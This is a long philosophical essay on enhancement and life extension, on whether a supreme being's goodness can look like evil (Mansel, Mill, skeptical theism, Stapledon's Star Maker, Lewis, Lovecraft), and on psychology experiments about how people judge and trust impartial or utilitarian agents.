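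Agar can also explain why the best level for him would be near the human one. He formed his attachments with human abilities, and those attachments might not survive a great change in either direction. Davies, in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, calls this kind of preference evaluative conservatism. Bostrom and Ord concede that such an attachment need not be irrational. In one experiment, researchers gave some students a mug and others a bar of chocolate, and about 90 per cent kept what they had received when they could have swapped it. Perhaps they had grown fond of it. Bostrom and Ord set this possibility aside because their subject is ethics rather than individual prudence, but Agar's argument is about prudence.

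But if attachment justifies staying human, it would also have justified staying an *Australopithecus*. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of these early human relatives debating whether to acquire modern human intelligence. The tribe could not have foreseen music or poetry, and might have refused for the sake of things they already loved. Agar can accept that they would have been wise to refuse. His argument therefore gives people who love human life a reason to keep it, but no reason to think it is better than what might come after it.

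### A life of a thousand years

In his letter, Bostrom estimates that people would live for about a thousand years on average if there were no lethal diseases and other causes of death stayed the same. That means a 1 in 1,000 risk of death each year. At that constant risk, half would die within about 690 years, and 37 per cent would reach a thousand.

Bostrom would begin with a value that nearly everyone has, the wish to avoid cancer at 60. People still have this wish at 80 or 130 if they are healthy. In a survey he cites, only 27 per cent of respondents wanted to live to 100 or older, but 64 per cent said that living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and not smoking. He suspects that many people who name a lower age are imagining the extra years as years of illness. He adds that a person offered a thousand years of life could choose to stop earlier.

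The reversal test supports him. In 2003 the US President's Council on Bioethics worried that much longer lives might be worth less, but said that it did not want shorter ones and did not regard the present lifespan as ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that anyone who thinks it would be bad either to lengthen or to shorten life needs to explain why. If a drug had kept pollution from shortening people's lives, and would lengthen them once the pollution cleared, few people would take up heavy smoking in order to die at the usual age.

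Agar writes in his letter that his argument about enhancement and identity gives no grounds for rejecting radical life extension. He had earlier objected to it for other reasons. Blackford reports Agar's worry that people who did not age would become extremely afraid of death and lose their attachments to those they now love.

Arithmetic gives some support to the worry about fear. A car journey with a one-in-a-million risk of death shortens a driver's life by an average of about 26 minutes if the driver has 50 years left, and by almost nine hours if the driver has a thousand. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research into ending ageing, has admitted that he is afraid of driving, though Blackford thinks this may just be a personal quirk. A 20-year-old today also has several times as many years to lose as a 75-year-old, yet young people are not generally thought to drive more carefully.

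The worry about attachment is more serious. Fifty years of marriage can take up most of an adult life today, but they would be a twentieth of a thousand-year one. A woman who loves her husband might not want to become someone who can barely remember him. That is a reason she has now, and being content in the year 2900 would not show that she was wrong to have it. But she might also want another fifty years with him, and then another fifty. Most people in good health would probably make the same choice each time. Bostrom seems to have the better case here, mainly because humans already have the values that favour a longer life.

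Lewis's theory is harder to apply to unfamiliar kinds of experience. Bostrom imagines someone on their 170th birthday listening to music "that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak". On Lewis's theory, whether this music is good for you depends on whether you would desire to desire it if you were perfectly acquainted with it. But if only a posthuman mind can follow the music, you would have to acquire such a mind to become acquainted with it. The change might alter your desires as well as your hearing, and it is unclear why the altered desires should determine what is good for you now.

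Bostrom would compare this to growing up, which also changes what people want. Agar answers that most children expect to grow up and want to, so their parents have reason to protect the interests of the future adult. A person who does not plan to become posthuman has no such reason to accept a posthuman's verdict on Mozart or Austen. Blackford adds that someone who decides to study classical music can meet people who already love it, whereas the first person to be radically enhanced would have nobody to ask. He recommends enhancement in small steps, so that people can stop and reconsider.

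Small steps would give each person a better idea of what comes next. A woman who loves Mozart might improve her hearing to follow more of the music's structure, then choose a further change because of what she heard. After many such changes she might find Mozart dull, even though she approved of each one when she made it. She would sincerely approve of the last change, but by then she would no longer care about the music she had made the first change to hear better.

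## A supreme being whose goodness looks like evil

If people cannot judge a posthuman's music, they may be even less able to judge the goodness of a god. Henry Longueville Mansel, an Oxford philosopher and clergyman, made a similar argument in *The Limits of Religious Thought Examined in Eight Lectures* (1858). Critics had called some Christian doctrines immoral, especially the doctrine that the innocent Christ suffered for the sins of the guilty. Mansel replied that they were measuring God by a human standard and had no reason to think it applied.

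### Mansel on the limits of human morality

In *Lecture VII*, Mansel began by attacking Kant's claim that the moral law binds every rational being. Mansel thought people could imagine another mind only by assuming it was like their own. So a law that seems to hold for all possible minds may hold only for human minds.

Mansel did believe in an absolute morality. He identified it with God's eternal nature, and thought it blasphemous to say that God had ever existed without goodness. But he held that humans know this morality only in a form adapted to human life. The commandments against killing and stealing, for example, are for creatures who can die and own things. Even the idea of duty implies a superior who gives orders and a subject who might disobey them. God has no superior, so his goodness can't consist in doing his duty.

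Mansel's best example was forgiveness. Suppose a man refuses to forgive a neighbour who broke his fence. He is probably exaggerating the injury, and he has surely done things he would like others to forgive. Mansel thought people have a duty to forgive for reasons like these. Since none of those reasons applies to God, it doesn't follow from our duty that God ought to forgive everyone freely.

This is a good argument, but it relies on ordinary moral reasoning. Mansel asked what the duty was for and found that its purpose was missing in God's case. People reason the same way when they explain why a judge may lock somebody up and a neighbour may not. A critic could apply the same method to the punishment of innocent people and conclude that it is wrong no matter who punishes them.

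Mansel also asked readers to imagine that the Bible had instead taught that God pardons anyone who repents. The critics, he argued, would then have objected that this made forgiveness too easy and encouraged people to sin. If it had taught that God forgives nothing and gives everyone exactly what they deserve, they would have called God harsh. Mansel inferred that moral reason could condemn any doctrine, and so deserved little trust against any of them. But being able to object to every doctrine does not make every objection equally good. Defence lawyers can find something to say against any witness, but juries still have reason to believe some witnesses more than others.

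Mansel then weakened his position by conceding that some doctrines and practices are too plainly corrupt to have come from God, a point he used to reject other religions. This implies that human moral judgement can recognise at least some of the things a good God would not do.

### Mill's dilemma

John Stuart Mill answered Mansel in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865). Hamilton, a Scottish philosopher, held that people know things only in relation to their own minds, and Mansel had applied this idea to religion.

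Mill argued that if "good" means something different when applied to God than when applied to a human being, people who call God good don't know what they are attributing to him and have no reason to admire it. Telling them that God's goodness may be of another kind amounts to telling them that God may not be good. If "good" keeps its ordinary meaning, people can use what they know about goodness to judge whether God is good, and acts that would be wicked in anyone else count against him.

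Mansel had appealed to God's infinity. Mill replied that nobody can picture infinite space either, but nobody imagines that a traveller who went far enough would reach a part of it with no length or breadth. He argued that infinite goodness would likewise still have to be goodness.

Mill saw that Mansel's view also threatened belief in the Bible. Christians trust what they take to be God's word because they think God would not deceive them. But if divine truthfulness may be quite unlike human truthfulness, God could be perfectly truthful in his own sense even if everything he told people was false.

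Mill would believe, given proof, that the world's ruler acts on principles that the best human morality condemns. But he refused to call such a being good, and wrote "to hell I will go" if it could send him there for refusing.

The dilemma leaves room for intermediate positions. On a theory like Boyd's, "good" can refer to a property that nobody can define, so the word could still refer to God's goodness even if people knew very little about it. But the theory would not give them a reason to praise that goodness, which is mainly what Mill demanded. C. S. Lewis, the Christian writer and literary scholar, came closer to meeting that demand in *The Problem of Pain* (1940). He agreed that calling God good would mean nothing if what is black to us could be white to God. But he compared God's goodness to a perfect circle and ours to a child's first attempt to draw a wheel. When the child has learned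 to draw, she will see that the circle is what she was trying to make all along.

In Lewis's comparison, divine goodness can surprise people, as long as they would recognise it once they understood it better. Mansel could not easily accept this condition, because he thought that no human idea could capture absolute morality.

A believer can also accept the ordinary meaning of "good" and say that God knows more than we do. Someone who had never heard of surgery might see a surgeon cut into a screaming child and think it was torture. The surgeon and the onlooker have the same moral standard, but only the surgeon knows that the child has appendicitis. Mill's dilemma does not rule out this kind of explanation.

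### Goods that nobody has thought of

Modern philosophers have developed this reply into a view called skeptical theism. Maitzen, in *The Moral Skepticism Objection to Skeptical Theism*, defines it as belief in God combined with doubt that humans can know God's reasons for permitting suffering. Its supporters use it to answer an argument that William Rowe made famous in 1979. Rowe imagined a fawn that is badly burned in a forest fire and lies in agony for several days before it dies. He argued that no one can think of any good that required this suffering, so there probably is none, and a perfectly good and all-powerful being would have prevented it. Rea, in *Skeptical Theism and the “Too Much Skepticism” Objection*, notes that philosophers now concentrate on animals that die alone in great pain and on children who suffer abuse.

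Skeptical theists reject Rowe's inference from "we can think of no good reason" to "there is probably no good reason". Stephen Wykstra argued that failing to see something is evidence of its absence only if we would expect to see it if it were there. A person who looks round a kitchen and sees no elephant can be sure that there is none, but a nurse who looks at a needle and sees no germs has learned almost nothing about whether it has germs on it. If God exists, his reasons might be as hard for us to see as the germs.

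Michael Bergmann says we have no good reason to think that the goods we know of are representative of all the goods there could be. A traveller who eats ten meals in one village and finds none of them spicy has learned something about the village, but not much about the continent's cooking. *On the consequences of skeptical theism* adds that people may also fail to see how a good they do know about depends on God's permitting some evil.

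Many skeptical theists hold that facts about evil are no evidence at all against God's existence, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* calls the No Weight Thesis. Peter van Inwagen, who defends it, describes himself as extremely sceptical about people's ability to discern the relevant moral truths, though he does not doubt that these truths exist.

*Sceptical theism* (McBrayer, 2015) mentions a common comparison between God and parents. A toddler cannot understand why her mother lets a stranger put a needle in her arm. But her mother holds her while it happens and tries to explain. Many people who suffer terribly feel that nobody is with them, so the comparison fits their situation less well.

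The view also creates a problem for believers. If people know too little about possible goods to say that an evil is pointless, they also know too little to explain what it is for. Someone who holds the view cannot consistently tell a grieving father that suffering builds character. *On the consequences of skeptical theism* includes an argument that the view undermines every attempt to say why God might be justified in allowing an evil.

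### The child in the pond

Suppose you walk past a pond in which a small child is drowning. If the drowning might be necessary for some good you cannot imagine, it is hard to see how you could know that you ought to pull her out. Critics say that skeptical theists have no way to decide, and McBrayer lists this moral paralysis among the main objections to the view. *The Problem of Evil, Skeptical Theism and Moral Epistemology* (2021) goes further and argues that the features that protect skeptical theism from attempts to disprove God's existence threaten to undermine moral knowledge altogether.

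One reply is that nobody knows the distant effects of their acts, whether or not they believe in God. A rescued child might grow up to commit murder or to cure malaria. If the unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, they cancel out on average, and people should act on what they know.

Assuming that unknown effects cancel out is a sensible way to decide what to do at the pond, but skeptical theists cannot easily use it. If the effects do cancel out, any onlooker who could save the child without effort, including God, probably does worse by letting her drown. If each such drowning had, say, a 40 per cent chance of serving a hidden purpose that justified it, the chance that ten unrelated drownings were all justified would be 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. A single purpose might justify all ten, so the real figure could be much higher, but the drownings would still be evidence that the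 onlooker is not good.

To avoid this result, skeptical theists can say that nobody can assign any probability to hidden purposes. But then the unknown effects no longer cancel out, and you again don't know what to do at the pond.

Their better reply is that your duty to save the child does not depend on the sum of all the consequences. A man who watches her drown because some good might come of it five centuries later has done wrong even if that good does come. This seems right to me about the man, and it means we can make ordinary moral judgments without knowing the distant future.

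But the reply raises the question of why God, who also watches, has no such duty. Believers may say that a creator has rights over his creatures that a passer-by lacks. Mansel said something similar about forgiveness, and Mill would again ask why anyone should call such a being good.

*Skeptical Theism, Moral Skepticism, and Divine Deception* (Seigal 2010) argues that skeptical theists also face a problem of trust, because they cannot rule out that God is deceiving people on the largest possible scale. If unknown goods could justify the fawn's death, they could also justify a false revelation. Mill had made the same complaint about a God whose truthfulness need not resemble ours.

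### What the Star Maker does

Mansel and the skeptical theists believe that God is good in some sense. In *Star Maker*, Olaf Stapledon (1937) imagined a creator whose supreme quality is not love. The narrator, an Englishman, travels among the stars and joins his mind with those of other creatures until he becomes the mind of the whole cosmos. When he meets its maker, he expects a loving welcome. Instead, the Star Maker looks him over as an artist looks at a finished work, notes the flaws and wants to start on the next one.

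In the dream that follows, the narrator sees the other universes. The first is only a rhythm, like a drumbeat. In a later one, the young Star Maker gives minds to some of his patterns. They fight one another and feel pain, something he had never thought of before. He watches with what seems to the narrator "almost diabolical glee". He makes another cosmos with a heaven and a hell, and fills it with creatures so weak that hell is soon overcrowded and heaven stays almost empty.

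Our cosmos is his first mature work. He loves its creatures, but without pity, because he thinks their value lies in their limits and struggles, and that saving them from these would destroy what they are.

This resembles the claim that suffering is necessary for some greater good, but in many of the later universes Stapledon describes, creatures reach the same goal of rich and harmonious awareness with far less suffering and waste. The Star Maker is limited only by logic, so he could have aimed at that goal without making a world as painful as ours. He might answer that only a painful world could contain these particular creatures. But human parents would not accept that as an excuse for deliberately having a child who would suffer if they could have had a different child who would not.

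### Why the narrator worships

The narrator first responds as Mill would have, crying out that the creature is nobler than the creator because the creature loves and the Star Maker does not. He is then ashamed, and decides that "virtue in the creator is not the same as virtue in the creature". He reasons that if the Star Maker loved a creature, he would only be loving part of himself, whereas a creature who praises the Star Maker praises something infinitely greater than itself.

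This argument is weak. It might show that the Star Maker's love would be a kind of self-love, but it doesn't show that he may torment his creatures, because being part of him doesn't make their pain hurt any less.

When the narrator sees the overcrowded hell, he tries several other excuses for the Star Maker. Perhaps the Star Maker is tormenting only himself, or logic makes remorse inseparable from betrayal, or the narrator worships only the Star Maker's good side. He rejects this last idea and admits that he adores the cruel side too, like a lover who denies or excuses the faults of the person he loves. He even wonders whether there is something cruel in his own nature. Smith (2018), in *Knowledge and Cosmos*, connects the novel with Gnosticism, a group of ancient religious movements. Many Gnostics blamed the world's evils on a lesser creator and looked to a higher God for rescue, but the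 narrator has no higher God to turn to.

His last protest is against the final and most perfect cosmos, where a few beings suffer intensely and never get the vision that consoles the rest. He says nothing could make up for this, and he wants to go home and stand with his own kind against the tyrant. Yet he had earlier been calm about the suffering of the ordinary creatures that composed his mind, which he thought minor compared with what he became, and he objects only when the victims are his equals. His horror may be justified, but his earlier calm shows how easily someone who gains from a large plan can overlook the harm it does to others.

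The narrator's protest fails because a vision of the Star Maker overwhelms him again. This time he sees an eternal spirit that understands every life completely, with sympathy but also with cruel delight in every horror. It puts contemplation before love. No one gives the narrator a reason to change his mind. He worships the spirit because he cannot help it, which is different from finding it good.

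### Stapledon's defence of detachment

Stapledon wrote his preface in March 1937, when he feared a war worse than that of 1914, and he expected readers to call the book a distraction from the fight against fascism. He answered that people in a just struggle tend to become partisan, and that someone should try to see human life as a whole with as little human prejudice as possible. He hoped this would make the crisis seem more significant and people more charitable to one another.

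He used "worship" to mean an experience of detachment from private, social and racial ends, which leads a person to value those ends in a new way instead of giving them up. He compared it to the admiration that a healthy, well-grown human being seems to deserve. He wrote that the experience is "a mere sham and a snare" if it does not produce a firm will to serve humanity.

Stapledon had been wary of detachment in his earlier book, *A Modern Theory of Ethics* (1929). He agreed with the Stoics that people need some distance from their desires, but thought that those who make an ideal of detachment either mistake a means for an end or are asserting themselves in disguise. He believed that people can discover an ideal, which he described as the greatest possible fulfilment of the tendencies of the universe. On this view, human ideals are imperfect attempts to describe this ideal.

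Stapledon's defence works well for detachment as a way of looking at things. A historian can study a massacre coldly and become more determined to prevent another. The defence works less well for admiring whoever arranged the massacre. Someone can marvel at the stars, accept that he will die and go home to help his neighbours without approving of a creator who enjoys their misery. Stapledon's own test is whether he helps them, and it is unclear why worshipping such a creator should make him more likely to do so.

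### "Sheer devil worship"

According to Lewisiana's *Quotations and Allusions*, Stapledon's earlier novel *Last and First Men* was one of the things that led C. S. Lewis to try writing science fiction, though its philosophy repelled him. In a letter to the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, Lewis wrote that *Star Maker*, which he misremembered as *Star Gazer*, "ends in sheer devil worship". A Pilgrim in Narnia's *A Sarcasta-Review of the Ransom Trilogy by J.B.S. Haldane* (2015) quotes the letter.

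Lewis mentioned Stapledon as evidence that a view like Weston's was coming. Weston, the villain of Lewis's novels, is a physicist who wants humans to take over other planets regardless of the harm to their inhabitants. Lewis told Clarke that a race bent on increasing its power through technology, without regard for ethics, would be a cancer in the universe. The comparison with Weston is unfair to Stapledon, who asked his readers to detach themselves from humanity's goals. The charge of devil worship is harder to answer, since the narrator says he adores the evil side of the Star Maker along with the good.

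Lewis gave his reasons for distrusting such a standpoint in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He imagined a reformer who dismisses traditional values as mere sentiment and wants to replace them with something more basic. The reformer might say that an act will preserve society, but that gives nobody a reason to do it unless society ought to be preserved, and the belief that it ought to be is itself a traditional value. If he appeals to instinct instead, he needs something other than instinct to choose among instincts that conflict. Lewis concluded that people can no more invent a new value than they can imagine a new primary colour.

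Lewis then supposed that some people managed to give up all inherited values and used science to decide what future human beings would care about. They would have no grounds for choosing one outcome over another, so they would follow their strongest impulses, which come from heredity, digestion and the weather. Lewis wrote that man's conquest of nature would turn out to be nature's conquest of man, in a passage that Larson (2011) reproduces in *Lewis, 1943*.

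Lewis accepted that people could criticise inherited values from within. For example, someone who has learned not to do to others what he would not want done to himself can come to see that he should also do them good. Stapledon's narrator instead lets reverence for what is greater than oneself override compassion, though many traditions teach both. Lewis would have asked what justified keeping one and dropping the other.

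The argument works against anyone who claims to judge without any values, but it does less to show that inherited values are correct. Lewis pointed out that human traditions widely agree about matters such as honesty, mercy and care for parents. But the women in Darwin's hive would have inherited values too, and they could use Lewis's argument to defend killing their brothers if a reformer objected out of pity.

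### Lovecraft's empty cosmos

The American horror writer H. P. Lovecraft thought there was no higher standard to worship or defy. In 1927 he told the editor of *Weird Tales* that all his stories assumed that human laws, interests and emotions have "no validity or significance in the vast cosmos-at-large". In "The Colour Out of Space", published that year, a meteorite falls on a family's farm in Massachusetts. Something in it poisons the soil, drives the family mad and slowly turns them to grey dust. Most of the thing then shoots back into the sky, and nobody finds out what it was or whether it meant harm.

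Mill could refuse to praise a wicked God, but refusing to praise the colour would make no sense, because it never claimed to be good and may not understand praise. Lovecraft's cosmos can neither correct human values nor condemn them, though he sometimes forgot that it cannot condemn them. In the same letter he called mankind a negligible race, which assumes that the cosmos ranks things. Williams made the same point about people who feel trivial under the night sky. Stapledon was more careful. In a note at the end of *Star Maker* he wrote that immensity is not good in itself and that a living man is worth more than a lifeless galaxy.

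Lovecraft inferred that people should keep to the traditions they grew up with, since they have nothing else to guide them. His own traditions included fierce racism. He could not have learned from the cosmos that this was wrong, but he might have learned it from the people he despised or from other values he already held.

### When looking evil is evidence

David Hume considered a similar range of possibilities in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), and his character Philo thought indifference by far the most likely. A calculation with invented numbers gives the same result. Suppose that whatever made the world was loving, cruel or indifferent, and that each starts with a probability of one third. Suppose also that a loving or a cruel maker would have a 10 per cent chance of producing a world with as much joy and misery as ours, and an indifferent one 50 per cent. Bayes'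 theorem then gives the indifferent maker a probability of 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71 per cent, and each of the others about 14 per cent.

A skeptical theist would object that nobody knows what a loving maker would allow. But then nobody knows what a cruel maker would allow either, since a cruel maker might permit joy to make its loss more painful. This skepticism protects belief in both makers equally, so all three hypotheses would stay at a probability of one third. A believer who wants to favor the loving maker needs other evidence of God's character.

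When a chess champion gives up her queen, a beginner who thinks it a blunder should doubt his own judgement, because he knows that she is trying to win and usually does. If he doesn't know whether she is trying to win, perhaps because she is playing her young nephew, the lost queen is some evidence that she isn't. Similarly, an apparently cruel act is weak evidence against the goodness of someone with a long record of kindness that we can check, but much stronger evidence against that of a stranger who merely says he is good. Power and intelligence are no substitute for such a record, because a cruel being could have both.

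It also matters whether the act or the motive looks evil. Unknown facts can explain why a good being would permit a death, as they can explain why a surgeon would cut into a child, but they cannot so easily explain why either would enjoy the suffering. If the narrator is right that the Star Maker takes a cruel delight in every horror, no good that results from the horrors would make the delight kind. He may be wrong, because he admits that his picture of the Star Maker is almost childishly human. That admission gives him a reason to doubt that the Star Maker is cruel, but no reason to think that the cruelty, if it exists, is really a higher kind of goodness.

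## Experiments on how people judge impartial agents

When a stranger defends a cruel act as being for the best, people usually don't know how kind he has been in the past, so they guess at his character from what he says. Psychologists study these guesses with sacrificial dilemmas, in which killing one person would save several others. In the best-known dilemma, the footbridge case, as many as nine in ten people refuse to push a man to his death to save the others. Researchers have studied what the people who would push him are like, and how those who refuse judge them.

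### The tenth person

In *The mismeasure of morals*, Bartels and Pizarro (2011) gave 208 undergraduates 14 sacrificial dilemmas and a set of personality questionnaires, in which they rated statements such as "I like to see fist-fights". One questionnaire measured psychopathy, which here means a tendency towards low empathy, callousness and thrill-seeking, not a medical diagnosis. Another measured Machiavellianism, a cynical and manipulative attitude to other people, and a third measured how meaningless the students found life.

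A student's approval of the sacrifices was weak evidence of callousness. Approval had a correlation of 0.38 with psychopathy, 0.35 with Machiavellianism and 0.21 with finding life meaningless, where 0 would mean no link and 1 a perfect one. If the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.38 means that about 62 per cent of the students in the top half for approval were also in the top half for psychopathy, compared with 50 per cent if there were no link.

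The choice of dilemmas may explain part of the link. In nine of the 14, the person deciding will also die unless they sacrifice somebody. In one, villagers are hiding from soldiers in a cellar, and a baby's crying will give them all away. A selfish person and a utilitarian might both smother the baby, for different reasons. The correlation with psychopathy averages about 0.27 across those nine dilemmas and 0.15 across the other five, though three of the five also differ in that they require only flipping a switch.

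Earlier researchers who tested psychiatric patients and criminal offenders had found no reliable link between psychopathy and approval. Bartels and Pizarro suggest that these people may have tried to sound normal because they feared their answers would affect their treatment or imprisonment. This is possible, but they offer no direct evidence for it.

Bartels and Pizarro criticised psychologists who score the utilitarian answer as correct and the other answer as an error. Under that scoring, the more callous students tended to count as better moral judges. Bartels and Pizarro did not conclude that utilitarianism is false, since the character of a theory's supporters cannot show whether it is true. They also noted that other researchers had linked utilitarian answers to careful deliberation and good working memory. People can apparently reach the utilitarian answer either because they think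 harder than most or because killing bothers them less.

### Harm for the greater good and equal concern

If people approve of the sacrifice because they care about everyone equally, they should show the same concern elsewhere. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) tested this in four online studies of Americans, reported in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*.

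In the first study, of 194 people, those who approved of the sacrifices were also more lenient about business misconduct, such as an executive padding his expense account (a correlation of 0.25). In the second, 283 people imagined receiving a $100 bonus and said how much they would give to a charity for the developing world. Those who approved of the sacrifices said they would give slightly less (a correlation of −0.12), though this link was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for psychopathy.

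The third study asked 190 people whether the well-off should help poor people abroad and give things up for future generations. Their answers had almost no relation to whether they approved of sacrificing one person to save more (r = −0.03). The fourth study gave 232 people new stories that stated outright which choice would do more good, such as helping disaster victims instead of buying a car. Again there was no relation (r = −0.04). People who scored higher on psychopathy were more likely to approve of sacrificing one person in every study except the third.

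The researchers also let people in the fourth study give away up to a dollar of real money. About 41 per cent gave nothing, and the amounts had no clear relation to psychopathy, views of the sacrifices or answers about the greater good. These studies give good evidence that approving of a sacrifice and saying one cares about everyone are separate opinions, but hardly any evidence about who would act on either.

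People who scored higher on psychopathy were less inclined to put family and country before the greater good, and less willing to say that anyone should give up comforts for strangers. Kahane and colleagues think this reflects weaker personal attachments. Someone can treat a mother and a stranger alike because he cares a great deal about both or very little about either. An onlooker who sees only the choice can't tell these motives apart, which may be one reason impartiality seems cold.

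People are not very impartial when they judge whether a sacrifice is acceptable. In studies that *Sidetracked by trolleys* cites, their answers depended heavily on whether those who would die or survive were foreigners or compatriots, and strangers or relatives.

Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, divided utilitarian thinking into two parts. One is instrumental harm, the willingness to harm innocent people for the greater good. The other is impartial beneficence, equal concern for everyone's well-being, even when it requires great personal sacrifice. They asked 960 people to rate 77 statements and kept the nine that best measured the two attitudes. One of the nine statements is that people should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it. Another is that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it would stop a bomb from killing hundreds.

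Among ordinary people, equal concern and harm correlated at only 0.14. In a second sample of 282 people, 67 scored above the midpoint for equal concern alone, 47 for harm alone and 50 for both. More empathetic people tended to score higher on equal concern and lower on harm. People higher in psychopathy also tended to score higher on harm, and more religious people tended to score higher on equal concern.

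The researchers also tested 81 people who worked or studied in moral philosophy, and the two attitudes were closely linked among them. This makes sense because a philosopher who accepts utilitarianism can derive both attitudes from it, whereas most people have no theory that connects the two.

In the sample of 282, however, people with more equal concern found the sacrifices somewhat less wrong (a correlation of −0.21), although the 2015 studies had found no such link. Kahane and colleagues suggest that the wording may matter, since the earlier dilemmas were about what "you" should do and the later ones were about somebody else. Until someone tests this, it is safer to call the two attitudes distinct than unrelated.

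The impartial judge is willing to kill a city's children and also counts distant creatures as much as those children. A reader may recoil from either attitude, and the two reactions need different explanations.

### Trusting someone with your money

Psychologists often measure trust with a game. You receive 10 credits and can give any number of them to a partner. The experimenter triples what you give, and your partner decides how much to return. If you give all 10 and your partner returns half of the 30, you both finish with 15. If your partner returns nothing, you finish with no credits.

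Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) showed people how someone else had answered a sacrificial dilemma and found that participants generally trusted those who refused the sacrifice more than those who approved of it. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, report that several other studies have replicated this. In a related experiment in *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment*, people associated refusing with warmth and approving with competence.

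People do not distrust everyone who weighs one harm against another. In one of the 2016 dilemmas, an injured soldier who was about to be captured asked his comrades to kill him so that the enemy could not torture him. People trusted those who would kill him more than those who would leave him behind. In a pilot study of 272 people by Bostyn and colleagues, participants preferred partners who would not push the man off the footbridge, but they preferred partners who would flood a small town to save a larger one.

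### Allies who do not calculate

The partner-choice hypothesis is a proposed explanation for why people usually distrust those who approve of a sacrifice. Reciprocal altruism explains why people can benefit from returning a partner's favours. But people also compete to be chosen as partners, and those whom others want as friends, spouses or allies get more help. Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018), in *The costs of being consequentialist*, give the example of somebody who would steal your laptop, sell it and use the money to save children's lives. However good their motives, you could not rely on this person to respect any commitment to you.

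A calculation with invented numbers shows why it might be worth giving up some generosity for reliability. Suppose one ally shares 3 units of food with you in most years, but in one year out of 20 her help would do more good elsewhere, so she abandons you and you lose 100 units. On average, you lose a little over 2 units a year. An ally who shares only 2 units a year but never leaves is much better for you. You would also want an ally who doesn't consider leaving, because one who stays because she has calculated that loyalty does the most good could reach a different answer next year.

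If people in the past chose allies in this way, selection could have favoured those who sincerely felt that they must not use or betray others, whatever the benefits. Everett and colleagues suggest that this might explain why such moral intuitions are so common. The experiments support the claim about which partners people prefer now, but they give much less support to the claim about evolution, because people could also learn to avoid calculating partners from a few bad friendships.

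### Janet's mother and Susan's grandson

The hypothesis also predicts that we will be wary of people whose equal concern for everyone leads them to help strangers instead of their families, because we want allies who will help us even when they could do more good for somebody else. Everett and colleagues compare such people to Mrs Jellyby in Dickens's *Bleak House*, who works for a distant community in Africa and neglects her own children.

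In the first of their four studies, 192 people read about one of two women. Janet could spend her weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding houses for families who had lost theirs in a flood. Susan had won $2,000 and could give it to her grandson to repair his car or buy mosquito nets for families at risk of malaria. Each participant learned what the woman chose and rated her from 1 to 7. The average ratings were:

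| | Helped her relative | Helped the strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 5.91 | 5.93 |
| Trustworthy | 6.02 | 5.60 |
| Loyal | 6.55 | 4.64 |
| Warm | 6.27 | 5.28 |
| Good as a friend | 6.10 | 5.05 |
| Good as a spouse | 6.09 | 4.90 |
| Good as a boss | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| Good as a political leader | 4.53 | 5.13 |

Participants thought the woman equally moral whether she helped strangers or her relative, but they would rather have her as a friend or spouse if she helped her relative. They also thought she was more strategic, though no less altruistic, if she helped strangers. Every rating in the table is above the midpoint of 4, so the woman who helped strangers seemed less warm but not sinister.

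People may have been responding partly to the reasons the women gave, since the impartial woman spoke of more happiness for more people and the other spoke of her duties. The results for different roles still fit the partner-choice hypothesis well, because a friend gains from your partiality, while a citizen is usually one of the strangers a partial leader would neglect.

Across all four studies, with 2,086 participants in total, Everett and colleagues found a strong preference for people who refused to harm one person for the greater good. Participants thought them more moral, preferred them for a range of roles and trusted them with more money. The preference for people who favoured their relatives was weaker, and it held for friends and spouses but not for political leaders. Much of what makes impartial agents look sinister therefore seems to be their willingness to do harm. Equal concern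 for everyone, by itself, mostly makes them less appealing as friends or spouses.

### Preferring people who agree

People may also just trust those who share their opinions. Bostyn and colleagues tested this in a study whose plan the journal accepted before they collected any data, which prevents researchers from choosing their analysis after seeing the results. They recruited 1,400 North Americans and excluded 470, mostly for failing a comprehension question that they later thought might have been confusing. Nearly all the results were the same when they included these people.

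The remaining 930 people played trust games in which they could see their supposed partners' answers to a sacrificial dilemma. The researchers varied five features of the dilemma: whether the harm required an action, whether it was deadly, how many people it would help, whether it was the means of helping them, and whether the person deciding had caused the problem. Some of these features affected trust, but the participants' own opinions mattered much more. Participants favoured partners who agreed with them about whether to make the sacrifice.

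A preference for people who agree with us could explain much of the earlier evidence. Suppose that 80 per cent of people refuse a sacrifice, and that everyone rates a person who agrees with them one point higher than a person who doesn't. Those who refuse will then be rated 0.6 points higher on average (0.8 minus 0.2), even if nobody cares about loyalty. In the 2018 study, Everett and colleagues adjusted for how wrong each participant thought the impartial choice was, but that adjustment does not remove a preference for people who agree.

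However, agreement cannot explain all the results. About 63 per cent of the people who read about Janet and Susan thought that the woman should help her relative. If they had simply preferred someone who agreed with them, the woman who helped her relative should have done better in every role, but she did worse as a political leader. Both explanations are probably partly right, since a utilitarian may like other utilitarians and still prefer a less impartial spouse.

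The distrust may also be inaccurate. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* reports experiments that used a version of the footbridge case with a trapdoor. Participants played the trust game in both roles, so the researchers could compare how trustworthy each person seemed with how trustworthy they were. Those who refused the sacrifice seemed more trustworthy than those who approved of it, but were no more trustworthy in fact.

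This result weakens the idea that an answer to a trolley problem reveals how someone will treat you. But the game involves strangers and small sums, and nobody in it has to choose between loyalty to a friend and the greater good. A person who would return your credits might still leave you behind in a disaster to save two other people. People who distrust impartial agents may therefore be wrong about their everyday honesty but right about how they would act in a disaster.

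### Measuring speciesism

An impartial agent would also refuse to favour humans just for being human. *The Psychology of Speciesism* describes a questionnaire that Caviola developed with Everett and Faber to measure how much people discriminate between individuals by species. People with higher scores were more willing to spend time helping homeless people than campaigning for basic rights for chimpanzees, and more likely to choose a charity for dogs over one for pigs.

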